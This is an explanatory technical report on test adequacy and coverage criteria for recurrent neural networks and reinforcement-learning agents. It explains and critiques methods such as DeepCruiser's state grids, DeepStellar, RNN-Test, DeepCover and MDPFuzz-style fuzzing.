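# State and Sequence Coverage in the Testing of Recurrent Networks and Reinforcement-Learning Agents

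## Test adequacy for models that depend on history

State coverage and sequence coverage measure how thoroughly a set of tests has exercised a machine-learning model whose behaviour depends on what happened earlier. One such model, the recurrent neural network, reads its input (a speech recording, for instance) piece by piece and carries information from each step to the next. Another, the reinforcement-learning agent, learns from rewards how to act, and each action can change the surroundings in which it acts next, as when a program steers a simulated car. With either kind, the same input can be harmless at one moment and lead to an error at another, so a list of the inputs tried is a poor guide to how much behaviour the tests have reached. Attempts to measure this better borrow their main ideas from ordinary software testing.

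### Adequacy in ordinary software

A test adequacy criterion is a rule for deciding whether a set of tests has exercised a program enough, or for measuring how close the tests have come. Zhu, Hall and May (1997) define both forms in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, a survey of two decades of research. As a stopping rule, the criterion is a function C(p, s, t) that takes a program p, its specification s and a test set t, and returns true if testing can stop and false otherwise. As a measurement, it returns a number from 0 to 1. A measurement becomes a stopping rule when the tester sets a required level, such as 0.9.

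Coverage, the most common measurement, is the share of a stated set of items that the tests have visited. For branch coverage, the items are the outcomes of the decisions in the code. Suppose a program prices a museum ticket at €3, halves the price for visitors under 18, and then takes off €2 for members. The two decisions have two outcomes each, which makes four branches. A test with an adult member gives a price of €1 and covers two branches. A test with a child who is not a member gives €1.50 and covers the other two. Both prices are right and branch coverage is 100%, but no test combines the two reductions, so the tests miss that a child who is a member would get a price of minus 50 cents. Path coverage, which counts complete routes through the program, would have shown the gap, because the tests have taken only two of the four routes. However, the number of routes multiplies with every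 further decision, and loops can make it unlimited.

Coverage is measured without checking whether the output is correct. A separate check, called the oracle, decides whether a test has passed or failed. A run that the oracle rejects is a failure, and the defect that causes it is a fault. A tester who priced the child member's ticket without checking the result would have raised path coverage but missed the fault.

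Researchers in the 1970s wanted a criterion strong enough that any program which passed an adequate test set would be free of errors. Zhu and colleagues recount that researchers soon realized no computable criterion could meet the conditions this required, and the field turned to practical approximations. The textbook chapter *Structural Testing* accordingly recommends coverage mainly as a way to find missing tests, and less as proof that testing is finished. A branch that no test has taken is a definite gap, however informative the overall percentage is.

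### From code coverage to neuron coverage

These measures give almost no information about a neural network's behaviour when applied to its code. The code multiplies inputs by weights, adds the products, applies a simple function and passes the result on, and nearly all of it runs for any input. The network stores what it has learned in the weights, which are numbers and contain no branches. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) found that a single randomly chosen input achieved 100% code coverage for most of the systems tested.

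Their replacement was neuron coverage, the first coverage measure made for neural networks. Neurons are a network's small computing units, and a neuron counts as activated when its output exceeds a threshold set by the tester. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test activates. If one test activates 80 of a network's 1,000 neurons and a second activates 100, including 60 of the same ones, coverage is 120 out of 1,000, or 12%. The single inputs that had run all the code each covered less than 10% of the neurons. Many refinements followed, and *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers in this line of work. Models that learn by acting received attention late. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) collected 144 papers on testing machine learning, and only one of them tested reinforcement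 learning.

### Recurrent networks and the objection to unrolling

Pei and colleagues defined neuron coverage for feed-forward networks, in which information runs once from input to output and nothing remains for the next input. A recurrent network has a loop. At each step it takes the next piece of the input together with its hidden state, the vector of numbers that it passes from one step to the next, and it produces an output and a new hidden state. In the notation of Du, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Cruiser*, the first paper to propose coverage criteria specially for such networks,

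$$(s_{i+1}, y_i) = f(s_i, x_i), \qquad s_0 = 0,$$

where $x_i$ is the piece of input at step $i$, $y_i$ the output and $s_i$ the hidden state. The sequence of hidden states that one input sequence produces is its trace.

A toy network with a single number as its hidden state shows the effect. Its new state is half the old state plus the input, and it raises an alarm when the new state exceeds 1. If it starts at 0 and receives the input 0.8 twice, its state first becomes 0.8, which raises no alarm, and then 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, which does. The outputs differ only because the network was in a different state when each input arrived.

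A tester can apply neuron coverage to a recurrent network by unrolling it, which means making one copy of the network per step and connecting the copies in sequence. The unrolled network has no loops, so the tester can treat it as a feed-forward network. *DeepTest* (2017), a study of networks that steer cars, did this and counted each neuron in each copy as a separate neuron.

Du and colleagues give two reasons against the practice. First, it ignores the network's internal state and so cannot reflect precisely how the network behaves over time. In the toy network, with an activation threshold of 0.2 (the value in *DeepTest*), the inputs 0.8 and 0.8 activate both copies of the only neuron, for 100% coverage. But the inputs 0.3 and 0.3, which lead to states of 0.3 and 0.45 and raise no alarm, also activate both copies. A tester who had tried only the second run would therefore see full coverage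 without triggering the alarm.

The second reason is that inputs of different lengths give unrolled networks of different depths, so coverage has no fixed total. Fifty neurons unrolled over 20 steps make 1,000 items, and over 30 steps 1,500. A test that activates 400 of them scores 40% in the first case and 27% in the second, and a test set that mixes both lengths has no obvious denominator. This problem is easier to avoid than the first. Chauffeur, a steering model in *DeepTest*, always works from the last 100 camera images, so its unrolled size need not change, but the first objection still applies to it. Du and colleagues therefore count abstract states, which are groups of similar hidden states.

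### Agents, policies and episodes

An agent works in a loop with its environment. At each step it observes the environment state, which for a car might be the positions and speeds of the vehicles around it, and chooses an action. The rule by which it chooses, usually a neural network, is its policy. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that expresses how well things are going. One run from an initial state to an end is an episode, and the sequence of environment states and actions in it, $(s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots)$, is its trajectory. (The letter $s$ now stands for a state of the environment.)

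The usual mathematical description is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step decisions in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action taken. *MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021), a paper on testing policies without access to their internals, defines it with a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T with $s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t)$, a reward function R and a policy π. The same methods apply to policies that don't come from reinforcement learning, and the paper also tests networks that learned from labelled examples or by imitating an expert.

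Two neighbouring subjects use similar terms. Research that uses reinforcement learning to find faults in other software tests that software, not the agent, and Zhang and colleagues classify it separately as machine learning-based testing. In reinforcement-learning theory, "coverage" refers to how well a dataset represents the states that a policy visits. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, explains that the guarantees for learning from fixed data depend on this coverage.

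### Where the history sits, and what one test is

History matters even in an MDP, where the next state depends only on the present one, because the present state is the product of earlier actions. For example, a policy with no memory may steer a car well from the middle of its own lane but badly from the wrong lane, which the car entered because of how the policy steered a few seconds before.

History can be held in the model or in the environment. A speech recogniser holds it all in its hidden state, because the recording is complete before the run begins and the network's output cannot change the next sound. With the memoryless driving policy, all the history is in the environment. A recurrent policy has both kinds, though a particular test may involve only one. Chauffeur has a recurrent part, but *DeepTest* ran it on images from a recorded drive, so its steering could not affect what it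 saw next. If the same network controlled a car, each error would change the images that follow as well as the hidden state. A tester needs access to the inside of the network to record hidden states, whereas Pang and colleagues could follow the states of the environment from outside.

For a recurrent network, one test is one input sequence. In Du and colleagues' experiments, this is an audio recording, and the oracle rejects the run if the transcription's error rate exceeds a threshold. For an agent, one test is an initial state or a configuration of the environment, such as the starting positions of the other vehicles. The policy and the environment then produce the rest of the episode. Pang and colleagues considered also changing states in the middle of a run but decided against it, because a sudden change breaks the continuity between successive states and any resulting failure might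 not occur on a real road. They also require that an optimal policy could avoid failure from the chosen initial state, because a crash that no policy could avoid, such as when a car starts a metre from a wall at full speed, reveals no fault in the agent.

The oracle for an agent has to judge the whole run, not each decision. Many tests of neural networks check for inconsistency, such as a large change in output when an image gets slightly darker. Pang and colleagues checked whether inconsistent decisions matter to an agent in a driving simulator. They made 1,000 ten-second runs of 100 frames each and forced the steering fully left or right in randomly selected frames. No runs ended in a collision with 1% of the frames altered, 6% did with 25% altered, and 11.5% did with 50% altered. The car usually recovered, which is good reason not to count every odd decision as a failure, although random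 errors are perhaps less dangerous than a policy that errs in the same direction for two seconds. The oracles that Pang and colleagues use check for concrete bad outcomes, such as a collision between vehicles or aircraft, or a simulated walker's head touching the ground.

### The fuzzing loop

No one can try every recording or every arrangement of traffic, and most arrangements that come up at random are uneventful. Two hours of random sampling for one driving agent gave Pang and colleagues a single collision. Many testing tools therefore rely on fuzzing, which repeatedly changes earlier inputs at random and keeps the promising ones for further change. The tools of Du and of Pang follow the same four steps, starting from a pool of initial inputs called seeds:

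1. Select an input from the pool.
2. Change it at random, within limits that keep it realistic.
3. Run the model on the changed input and apply the oracle. If the run fails, store the input as a failing test.
4. If the run passes, check whether it reached something that earlier tests had not. If it did, add the changed input to the pool; if not, discard it. Return to step 1.

The fourth step uses coverage, and this use is called coverage guidance. Suppose the pool has covered 40 of 100 items, and a changed input passes its test but covers a 41st. An unguided tool would discard this input because it exposed no failure, but a guided tool keeps it as a starting point for further changes. Another small change to it may reach regions that no single change to the original seeds could have reached.

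The limits in the second step depend on the kind of test. Du and colleagues alter recordings with eight transformations, including white noise and changes of speed and volume, and restrict how these combine so that a listener should still hear the same words. Pang and colleagues alter only the initial state. They also adapt the first step so that they are more likely to select a seed if a slight change to its initial state greatly changes the total reward. In the fourth step, they keep an input if its episode earned less reward than the episode of the input it came from, or if its sequence of states has a high novelty score, meaning that it is unlike those of earlier runs. They use this score in place of coverage, but it is not coverage in the strict sense because it does not measure a share of a total.

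The loop needs a stopping condition, and an adequacy criterion could return to its older role by supplying one. Guo and colleagues name a set level of coverage as one possible stopping condition and the exhaustion of computing resources as another. Du and Pang ran the loop for twelve hours in their experiments, using the coverage measure to guide the search but not to decide when the model had been tested enough.

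Using coverage to guide testing assumes that wider exploration makes errors more likely to turn up. Mazouni (2025), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, did not find that this held for the guidance in MDPFuzz. The value of coverage as a guide also depends on what the tester chooses to count. The branches of the ticket program can be listed from its code, but the speech recogniser that Du and colleagues tested has a hidden state of 2,048 numbers, which hardly ever takes exactly the same value twice. A tester has to decide which of those values are close enough to count as one.

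## State and transition coverage of recurrent networks

DeepCruiser, a tool by Du and colleagues, records the hidden states that a trained network passes through and sorts them into the cells of a grid, treating states in the same cell as one. It then measures how many of those cells a set of tests has visited. A year later, the same six researchers revised the method in *DeepStellar*, which keeps the grid, simplifies the model built on it, and adds a comparison with random testing.

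### From hidden states to a grid

The tester first runs the trained network on its training data and records the hidden state at every step. Together, these traces represent the behaviour the network has learned. The method needs the hidden states but not the weights, which makes it grey-box in the terminology of the survey by Guo and colleagues. Du and colleagues applied it to DeepSpeech, Mozilla's open-source speech recogniser. Their computers could handle only a random 20% of the training data, which produced roughly 44 million hidden states, or about 90 billion numbers.

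Principal component analysis then reduces each state to fewer numbers. This standard method finds the directions in which a cloud of points is most spread out. If two of the hidden numbers nearly always rise and fall together, a single axis along their common direction captures most of the variation in both. The tester keeps the first k axes and ignores differences along the rest. All the DeepCruiser experiments keep three, so each state of 2,048 numbers becomes a point in three-dimensional space. Du and colleagues do not report how much of the variation the three axes retain. This omission matters because two states that differ only along a discarded axis land in the same cell, however fine the grid is.

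The next step cuts each axis into m intervals of equal length. If $lb_d$ and $ub_d$ are the lowest and highest values that the recorded states take on axis d, then interval i, counting from 0, is

$$e_i^d = \left[\, lb_d + i\,\frac{ub_d - lb_d}{m},\;\; lb_d + (i+1)\,\frac{ub_d - lb_d}{m} \,\right].$$

For example, an axis from −3 to 5 split into four equal intervals has intervals of length 2, and the value 1.5 falls in the third. Splitting $k$ axes into $m$ intervals each gives $m^k$ cells, and each cell is an abstract state. Three axes with ten intervals each give 1,000 cells.

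Transitions merge in the same way. All trace steps from cell A to cell B count as a single abstract transition, and so do all steps that stay within A. Because of this merging, the model can allow routes that no training input took. For example, if one trace goes from A to B and another goes from B to C, the model allows the route A, B, C.

Finally, the tester estimates how likely each transition is. DeepCruiser sorts the inputs into groups as well and estimates, for each cell $\hat{s}$ and input group $\hat{x}$, the share of recorded steps that went on to cell $\hat{s}'$:

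$$\Pr\nolimits_{\hat{x}}(\hat{s}, \hat{s}') = \frac{\text{recorded steps from } \hat{s} \text{ to } \hat{s}' \text{ under } \hat{x}}{\text{recorded steps out of } \hat{s} \text{ under } \hat{x}}.$$

The result is a Markov decision process with inputs in place of actions. DeepStellar omits the inputs and estimates only how often each cell follows another, which makes its model a Markov chain.

Transitions between cells have probabilities, even though the network contains no randomness, because each cell holds many different states. In the toy network from the previous section, the new state is half the old state plus the input, and a state above 1 raises an alarm. If we divide its single axis into intervals of length 0.5, the states 0 and 0.45 are both in the lowest interval. With the input 0.8, the network moves from 0 to 0.8, in the second interval, and from 0.45 to 1.025, in the third,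 where it raises the alarm. The same cell and input can therefore lead to two different cells.

Other researchers had already divided up hidden states to extract readable rules from recurrent networks. Omlin and Giles used equal intervals in 1996. Others grouped the states with k-means, a clustering algorithm that places a chosen number of centres among the points and assigns each point to the nearest one. Weiss and colleagues trained a classifier to draw new boundaries wherever a region had to be split. Du and colleagues chose the grid because it requires much less computation on large networks and because the tester can adjust its precision by changing k and m. Placing a point in a grid takes one division per axis, while a straightforward k-means with 40,000 centres would need about 1.8 trillion distance calculations for a single pass over 44 million states, and it makes many passes. However,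 the grid's boundaries fall at fixed distances, whether or not the network behaves differently on either side of them.

### The coverage measures

Let $\hat{S}_M$ be the set of abstract states that the training data visited and $\hat{S}_T$ the set that the tests visited, and let $\hat{\delta}_M$ and $\hat{\delta}_T$ be the corresponding sets of abstract transitions. Basic state coverage and basic transition coverage are

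$$\mathrm{BSCov} = \frac{|\hat{S}_T \cap \hat{S}_M|}{|\hat{S}_M|}, \qquad \mathrm{BTCov} = \frac{|\hat{\delta}_T \cap \hat{\delta}_M|}{|\hat{\delta}_M|}.$$

Both measure how much of the behaviour seen in training the tests have repeated. A cell that only the tests reach adds nothing to either, so a third measure deals with the cells outside $\hat{S}_M$. The distance between two cells is the number of single-interval steps, along any axis, that lead from one to the other. If $B_n$ is the set of unvisited cells whose distance from the nearest training cell is at most n, then state boundary coverage is

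$$n\text{-SBCov} = \frac{|\hat{S}_T \cap B_n|}{|B_n|}.$$

DeepCruiser calls this k-step coverage, but this report uses n, as DeepStellar does, because k already stands for the number of axes. The split between familiar and unfamiliar regions comes from DeepGauge, a set of criteria for feed-forward networks. According to Guo and colleagues, DeepGauge splits each neuron's output range at the lowest and highest values seen in training.

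A three-by-three grid can illustrate all three measures. Suppose the training data visits the cells (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1) through the transitions (0,0)→(1,0), (1,0)→(1,1) and (1,1)→(1,0). A test then follows the path (0,0)→(1,0)→(2,0).

- The test visits two of the three training cells, so state coverage is 2/3.
- Of the three training transitions it takes only (0,0)–(1,0), so transition coverage is 1/3. Its other transition, (1,0)–(2,0), is new and does not count.
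- Four unvisited cells are one step away from a training cell: (0,1), (2,0), (2,1) and (1,2). The test reaches (2,0), so 1-step boundary coverage is 1/4.

With two steps, the boundary also includes the remaining cells (0,2) and (2,2), and coverage falls to 1/6. Unlike the simplified grid in this example, a real grid ends at the outermost training states, so the last interval of each axis would contain a training state. Du and colleagues note that the distance also extends to cells beyond the edge of the grid. If the tester counts those cells, the 1-step boundary here gains three cells and coverage for the same test is 1/7.

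Du and colleagues describe transition coverage as the stricter of the two basic measures, since a test set that covers every known transition also covers every known state. This holds at 100% transition coverage, but a test set with 80% may have visited only a few well-connected states and missed most of the others.

DeepCruiser has two further measures that involve the inputs. Input space coverage is the share of the pairs of a state and an input group seen in training that the tests have also tried. As printed, the formula also counts input groups that are new at a state, so the result can exceed 100%. Weighted input coverage scores each pair from 0 to 1 by adding up the training probabilities of the outcomes that the tests have reached. If an input group led from some state to A in three quarters of the training steps and to B in the rest, a test that reaches A scores 0.75, and a second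 test that reaches B adds the remaining 0.25. In the toy network, a single run from state 0 with the input 0.8 that doesn't raise the alarm covers the pair fully under input space coverage, but only partly under weighted input coverage.

DeepStellar replaces these two with weighted state and weighted transition coverage, which give more weight to states and transitions visited often in training. If 10% of the recorded states in the example lie in (0,0), 60% in (1,0) and 30% in (1,1), the test scores 70% instead of 67%. On real networks the gap can be much wider, because common states are easy to reach. In one experiment by Du and colleagues, 100 ordinary recordings covered 67.9% of the abstract states of an older version of DeepSpeech but 99.7% by weight, which leaves almost no room to tell test sets apart. They also tried reversed weights that favour rare states, but these gave the tester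 no new information on two networks that recognise handwritten digits. The reversed state measure was basic state coverage divided by a nearly constant factor (about 9.8 for one network and 16.5 for the other), and the reversed transition measure agreed with basic transition coverage to within 0.01 of a percentage point.

### What the percentages depend on

Du and colleagues ran DeepCruiser on DeepSpeech for 12 hours with each of four grids, using 100 recordings as seeds, to see how far fuzzing could raise coverage. They tested only basic state coverage and left the other four measures for later work.

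| Intervals per axis | Cells in the grid | Abstract states seen in training | Coverage of the seeds | Coverage after 12 hours | States covered after 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 553 | 26.1% | 43.2% | about 239 |
| 20 | 8,000 | 3,291 | 20.1% | 40.5% | about 1,333 |
| 50 | 125,000 | 40,589 | 12.3% | 36.2% | about 14,700 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 263,106 | 5.5% | 28.4% | about 74,700 |

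(DeepStellar gives 533 states for the coarsest of these grids and an identical 3,291 for the next, so either 553 or 533 is probably a misprint.)

Coverage rose on every grid, but the percentages in different rows are not comparable. The 43.2% in the first row represents about 239 states, while the 28.4% in the last represents about 74,700, more than 300 times as many. A figure of 40% state coverage for a speech recogniser therefore means little without k, m and the data used to fix the grid. Du and colleagues conclude that the tool works better with finer grids, because coverage grew by 416% relative to its initial value on the finest grid and by 66% on the coarsest. Much of that difference comes from the finest grid's lower initial coverage. In percentage points, coverage rose by 22.9 on the finest grid and 17.1 on the coarsest.

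A finer grid separates similar inputs better. The researchers measure the similarity of two runs as the number of abstract states that both visit, divided by the number that at least one of them visits. It is 1 when the runs visit the same states and 0 when they share none. On a coarse grid in DeepStellar, recordings of "this book is about science" and "this book is about literature" have a similarity of 0.71, and their traces diverge only towards the end. For DeepCruiser, Du and colleagues made 10,000 slightly altered versions of 100 recordings and compared each with its original. With 10 intervals per axis, more than 90% of the pairs had a similarity of at least 0.3, and over 5% had a similarity of at least 0.9, so the grid barely separated those versions from their originals. With 100 intervals, more than 85% of the pairs had a similarity of 0.1 or less.

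They interpret this as greater precision, and up to a point it is. But a listener should hardly notice these changes, and a grid on which nearly every such change leads to different states is of doubtful use for selecting inputs. If almost every input adds coverage, the fuzzing loop keeps almost every input that passes, and coverage-guided fuzzing becomes close to random mutation.

The DeepStellar experiments, which cover 13 grids, show that refining the grid helps only up to a point. For two versions of DeepSpeech, Du and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between the similarity of two runs and the difference between their transcripts. On a useful grid the correlation should be clearly negative, because runs that share more states should produce more similar text. For the version that DeepCruiser had tested, the correlation for state similarity was −0.36 on the coarsest grid (two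 axes, five intervals), −0.62 with six axes and ten intervals, and −0.40 with six axes and 40 intervals. For transitions, it weakened from −0.59 to −0.13 between the last two of these grids. For the older version, the state correlation weakened from −0.54 to −0.06, which is close to zero.

The size of the finest grid explains the drop. It had more than 14 million abstract states and 37.6 million transitions, or fewer than three transitions per state, compared with about 20 per state for three axes and ten intervals. At that resolution the grid hardly groups any states together, so the model is close to a list of the training traces. The best values came from six axes, which suggests that the three axes used in the DeepCruiser experiments discard differences that affect the output.

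No single grid setting suits every network, so a tester has to choose one for each, and the choice affects every later coverage figure. Du and colleagues also used the similarity of runs to detect adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered very slightly to make the network err. For the older DeepSpeech, state similarity on three axes worked best with ten intervals, with a detection score of 89%, where guessing would score 50%. With 80 intervals, the score fell to exactly 50%. For one of the digit networks, however, 80 intervals gave the best score, about 97% against one type of attack.

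### The link between coverage and errors

In DeepCruiser, Du and colleagues took 100 recordings that DeepSpeech had transcribed perfectly and made 10,000 altered versions of them. They plotted the error rate of each transcript against the similarity between the altered run and the original. Runs with more errors tended to share fewer states with their originals, most visibly on the fine grids. The paper calls this a strong correlation but gives no coefficient, and concludes that a tester who raises state coverage is likely to find more errors.

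The conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. Similarity compares one input with its own seed, while coverage describes a whole set of tests. A hundred altered recordings could each differ greatly from their seeds and still all fall into the same few cells, so coverage would barely increase. Low similarity and errors also have a common cause. Loud white noise pushes the hidden states away from their usual course and makes the words harder to recognise, so stronger noise would lower similarity and produce more errors even if visiting new states had no bearing on errors. To separate the effect of noise from the effect of visiting new states, the researchers would have had to compare recordings with equal amounts of distortion, or test sets of equal size and similar distortion but different coverage.

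In the 12-hour runs, the average error rate of the generated recordings was higher on finer grids, which Du and colleagues take as further support. The fuzzing loop could also explain the higher error rate. A finer grid makes the tool keep more inputs, and each kept input can later receive a second or third transformation, within the limits on volume, speed and clearness. More of the resulting recordings therefore carry several distortions at once. A run with the same transformations and no coverage guidance would have helped to distinguish between these explanations, but the DeepCruiser paper reports none.

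In one DeepStellar experiment, Du and colleagues started with 100 ordinary recordings and added either 1,100 slightly altered ones or 1,100 adversarial ones, which make the older DeepSpeech output a command chosen by the attacker. The two sets are the same size, so size cannot explain a difference in coverage. With three axes and ten intervals, state coverage rose from 67.9% to 74.5% with the altered recordings and to 74.1% with the adversarial ones. With six axes, it rose from 13.7% to 26.0% with the altered recordings and to 35.4% with the adversarial ones. The researchers suggest that the adversarial recordings may score higher because their transcripts contain more errors on average. Boundary coverage never exceeded 0.2% for any of the speech recordings. Many of those cells may be unreachable by any input, in which case a low score would not reflect the quality of the tests.

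The second improvement is the inclusion of a baseline. Du and colleagues compared four strategies on the two digit networks, which process each image as a sequence: fuzzing guided by state coverage, fuzzing guided by transition coverage, random testing, and *DeepTest*, which uses neuron coverage on the unrolled network. They ran each strategy for six hours, starting from 100 images, and averaged the results over five repetitions. The first three columns of figures below are for an LSTM and the last three are for a GRU, two common designs of recurrent network.

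| Strategy | LSTM: states | LSTM: transitions | LSTM: failures | GRU: states | GRU: transitions | GRU: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided by states | 97.8% | 53.4% | 87,596 | 95.9% | 42.8% | 69,777 |
| Guided by transitions | 97.8% | 96.4% | 41,614 | 96.0% | 93.9% | 35,228 |
| Random | 86.2% | 73.9% | 2,219 | 88.8% | 71.8% | 19,738 |
| *DeepTest* | 65.4% | 26.2% | 300 | 69.0% | 21.3% | 244 |

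Both guided strategies found more failures than random testing. This is the best evidence for coverage guidance in the two papers, but it is weaker evidence that coverage measures test quality. On both networks, random testing covered many more transitions than state-guided fuzzing but found far fewer failures. Transition-guided fuzzing matched state-guided fuzzing in state coverage and covered nearly twice as many transitions, but found only about half as many failures. Ranking the four test sets by transition coverage would put the state-guided set, which found the most failures, third.

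The size of the advantage is also uncertain. The paper's abstract claims three times as many adversarial inputs as random testing, which fits the GRU network (3.5 times) but not the LSTM network, where the figures imply a factor of almost 40. Random testing found nine times as many failures on one network as on the other, which is surprising because their accuracy is almost the same. Du and colleagues describe their baseline only as random testing without coverage guidance, so it is unclear whether it could alter the same image repeatedly, as the guided strategies can. If it could not, repeated mutation explains part of the gap. The totals also count failures rather than distinct faults, and 87,596 failures from 100 images is nearly 900 per image, so many of them may stem from the same fault. Neither paper includes a comparable baseline for speech, where the hidden states are far larger.

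### Counting single units instead of regions

*RNN-Test* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) measures coverage without the grid or the training data. (The 2025 survey is by a different Guo.) The team had tried neuron coverage on a language model with two layers and ten time steps, counting each layer at each step as one neuron. That gave only 20 items, and at most four inputs covered all of them. Their replacement metrics use the individual numbers, or units, in the state vector.

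Hidden state coverage starts from the observation that the largest number in the vector tends to have the most influence on the prediction. Each unit should therefore be the largest at some point during testing. If H contains all the hidden numbers for T time steps, L layers, B inputs and E units per vector, the definition is

$$\mathrm{HS\_C} = \frac{|\{e \in h : h \in H,\; e = \max(h)\}|}{|H|}, \qquad |H| = T \times L \times B \times E.$$

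Taken literally, this measure equals 1/E for any batch of inputs, because each vector has exactly one largest number, ignoring ties. It is informative only if the tester keeps a record across inputs and marks a unit as covered, at a given step and layer, once any input has made its value the largest there. A network with two layers of 200 units, run for ten steps, then has 4,000 items to cover. One input covers 20 of them, or 0.5%, so full coverage takes at least 200 inputs. Guo and colleagues found in experiments that coverage stayed very low with small numbers of inputs.

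Cell state coverage applies to LSTM networks, which carry a second vector, the cell state, as a longer-term memory. The tester uses the tanh function to map each number in the cell state to the range from −1 to 1, then divides that range into five sections. Each section's coverage is the share of cell-state numbers that fall in it. The method focuses on the outer sections because most values lie near the middle and few reach them.

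Unlike the grid, both measures treat each unit separately. Five inputs might take each of two units through all five sections, although the two units together have 25 combinations of sections. Branch coverage has the same weakness in ordinary programs. A grid counts combinations, but only along the few axes that the tester has kept.

Guo and colleagues use their measures to guide the search, calculating how to alter an input so that units close to being covered increase further, rather than changing inputs at random. In a test on 20 recordings with DeepSpeech, this guidance alone worsened the transcript for 10% of inputs when it aimed at neuron coverage, 40% for hidden state coverage and 55% for cell state coverage. Random noise did so for about 41%. Only cell state coverage did better than noise, but its average error score was 5.35, slightly lower than the 5.50 for the untouched recordings.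 The full method, which also tries to make successive states inconsistent with one another, worsened the transcript for every input.

They also compared coverage with how badly the networks performed and found only weak positive or even negative correlations, but they do not report the figures. Coverage differed by less than five percentage points between methods whose success differed widely. They advise judging a testing method more by its effect on the network's performance than by the coverage it achieves. This result is notable because the group was proposing two new coverage measures, but it rests on three networks and very small test sets.

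### A state machine from clusters

In *DeepCover*, Golshanrad and Faghih (2024) object that a fixed grid cuts across the patterns in the data. They instead run k-means on the hidden states from the full training set, and each cluster becomes one abstract state of a state machine. Because a test may enter regions that training never reached, a new hidden state that belongs to a cluster at the edge but lies farther from its centre than a set limit starts a new abstract state. Their networks are small, with 64 hidden units, and classify handwritten digits or recognise eight spoken words such as "stop" and "left".

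Golshanrad and Faghih choose the number of clusters by looking at where the training sequences end. Purity is the share of sequences that get the same predicted label as the majority of those ending in the same abstract state. Richness is the average number of sequences that end in each such state. The score is purity to the tenth power times richness, so machines score well if they have few states and rarely mix labels. For an LSTM network on spoken words, a DeepStellar grid produced 187,660 states with a purity of 99%, but an average of only 1.4 sequences per final state. Clustering produced 25 states with a purity of 93% and 256 sequences per final state. For a GRU network on the same task, the grid produced just 14 states, and purity fell to 36%. The comparison favours clusters partly because the score, which Golshanrad and Faghih designed, favours them. But it confirms how erratic the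 number of abstract states can be with a grid.

All six of their coverage criteria concern the abstract state in which a sequence ends. Basic final state coverage, for example, takes the final states seen in training and measures the share in which at least one test also ends. Another criterion pairs each final state with the predicted label, two more weight these pairs by how common or rare they are, and the remaining two count endings in states where no training sequence ended. This suits a classifier, which gives its answer after the last step. It would suit a speech recogniser like DeepSpeech less well, because the transcript depends on states throughout the recording, but two sequences that end in the same state count as equal even if their earlier states differ.

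To validate the criteria, Golshanrad and Faghih generated 1,000 test sets of 1,000 inputs each by random transformations. For each criterion, they selected the inputs that fall in the area it targets, such as those that end in a new final state. They compared the network's accuracy on these inputs with its accuracy on the full test sets, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of values could plausibly come from the same distribution. They repeated this for ten combinations, pairing each of five networks with a state machine built from a grid and one built from clusters. They also included their own versions of DeepStellar's five criteria.

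DeepStellar's basic and weighted transition criteria showed a significant difference in all ten combinations, and its criterion for states outside the training region did so in nine. Basic state coverage, the measure behind every DeepCruiser result, did so in five combinations, and weighted state coverage in two. Only one of the five involved handwritten digits. Three of the six new criteria showed a significant difference in all ten combinations. They cover sequences that end in a known state where no training sequence ended, pairs of final states and labels, and the same pairs weighted towards common ones. The criterion for sequences that end outside the training region showed a significant difference in nine combinations, basic final state coverage in six, and pairs weighted towards rare ones in four. The paper's text lists basic final state coverage among the consistent criteria, but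 its tables do not support this.

A significant result shows that accuracy inside the targeted area differs from overall accuracy, in either direction, but not that coverage finds faults. The network could well be more accurate than usual on transitions familiar from training, and a test set that concentrated on them would then find fewer errors. With 1,000 test sets on each side, the test can also detect differences too small to matter in practice. Basic state coverage probably did poorly because almost every input visits some state known from training, so the targeted inputs are nearly the whole test set and there is little left to compare.

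In another experiment in the same paper, Golshanrad and Faghih trained a decision tree to predict, from a sequence's path through the state machine, whether the network would misclassify it. The tree scored 0.87 to 0.93 with clusters and 0.79 to 0.87 with grids, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. In their ranking of the tree's features, 78% of the predictive information came from the share of training sequences in the final state that had the same predicted label as the new input, 5% from the number of new transitions, and 1.3% from the number of new states. In these networks, an input was most likely to be misclassified when it ended in a state where training examples with different labels mix. The tests can easily have covered such a state already, and nothing directs a coverage-guided search back to a state it has marked as visited.

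## Coverage of the states and actions an agent meets

The numbers in an environment state, such as a car's speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead or the angle of a robot's knee, have a meaning that a single hidden unit usually lacks. The tester can therefore describe an untested region in ordinary words, such as high speed with a short gap. Getting the agent into that region is harder than describing it, because the tester normally chooses only how an episode starts.

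### Dividing up the ranges seen in training

Trujillo and colleagues made an early proposal in 2020 that stayed inside the network. They applied neuron coverage to the policy, either at a single step or cumulatively over many episodes. Shi, Yin and Zheng (2024), in *Multi-granularity coverage criteria for deep reinforcement learning systems*, count environment states and actions instead. As Guo and colleagues describe the method in their 2025 survey, the tester takes the range that each state variable and each action variable covered during training, and these ranges together form the space that the tests should explore. The criteria are as follows:

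- State boundary coverage measures whether the tests reach the boundaries of the state space.
- K-multisection state coverage divides the state space into equal sections and measures the share that the tests visit.
- Action boundary coverage and K-multisection action coverage apply the same two ideas to the actions.
- State-action coverage is the number of different state-action pairs in the tests, divided by the number of possible pairs.
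- Optimized state coverage looks at state variables singly, in pairs or in larger groups, and measures the share of their combined sections that the tests visit.

If there are $D$ state variables, each cut into $K$ intervals, the last criterion for groups of $r$ variables is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_r = \frac{\text{visited combinations of } r \text{ intervals}}{\binom{D}{r}\,K^r}.$$

With $r = D$ the denominator becomes $K^D$, which is the full grid.

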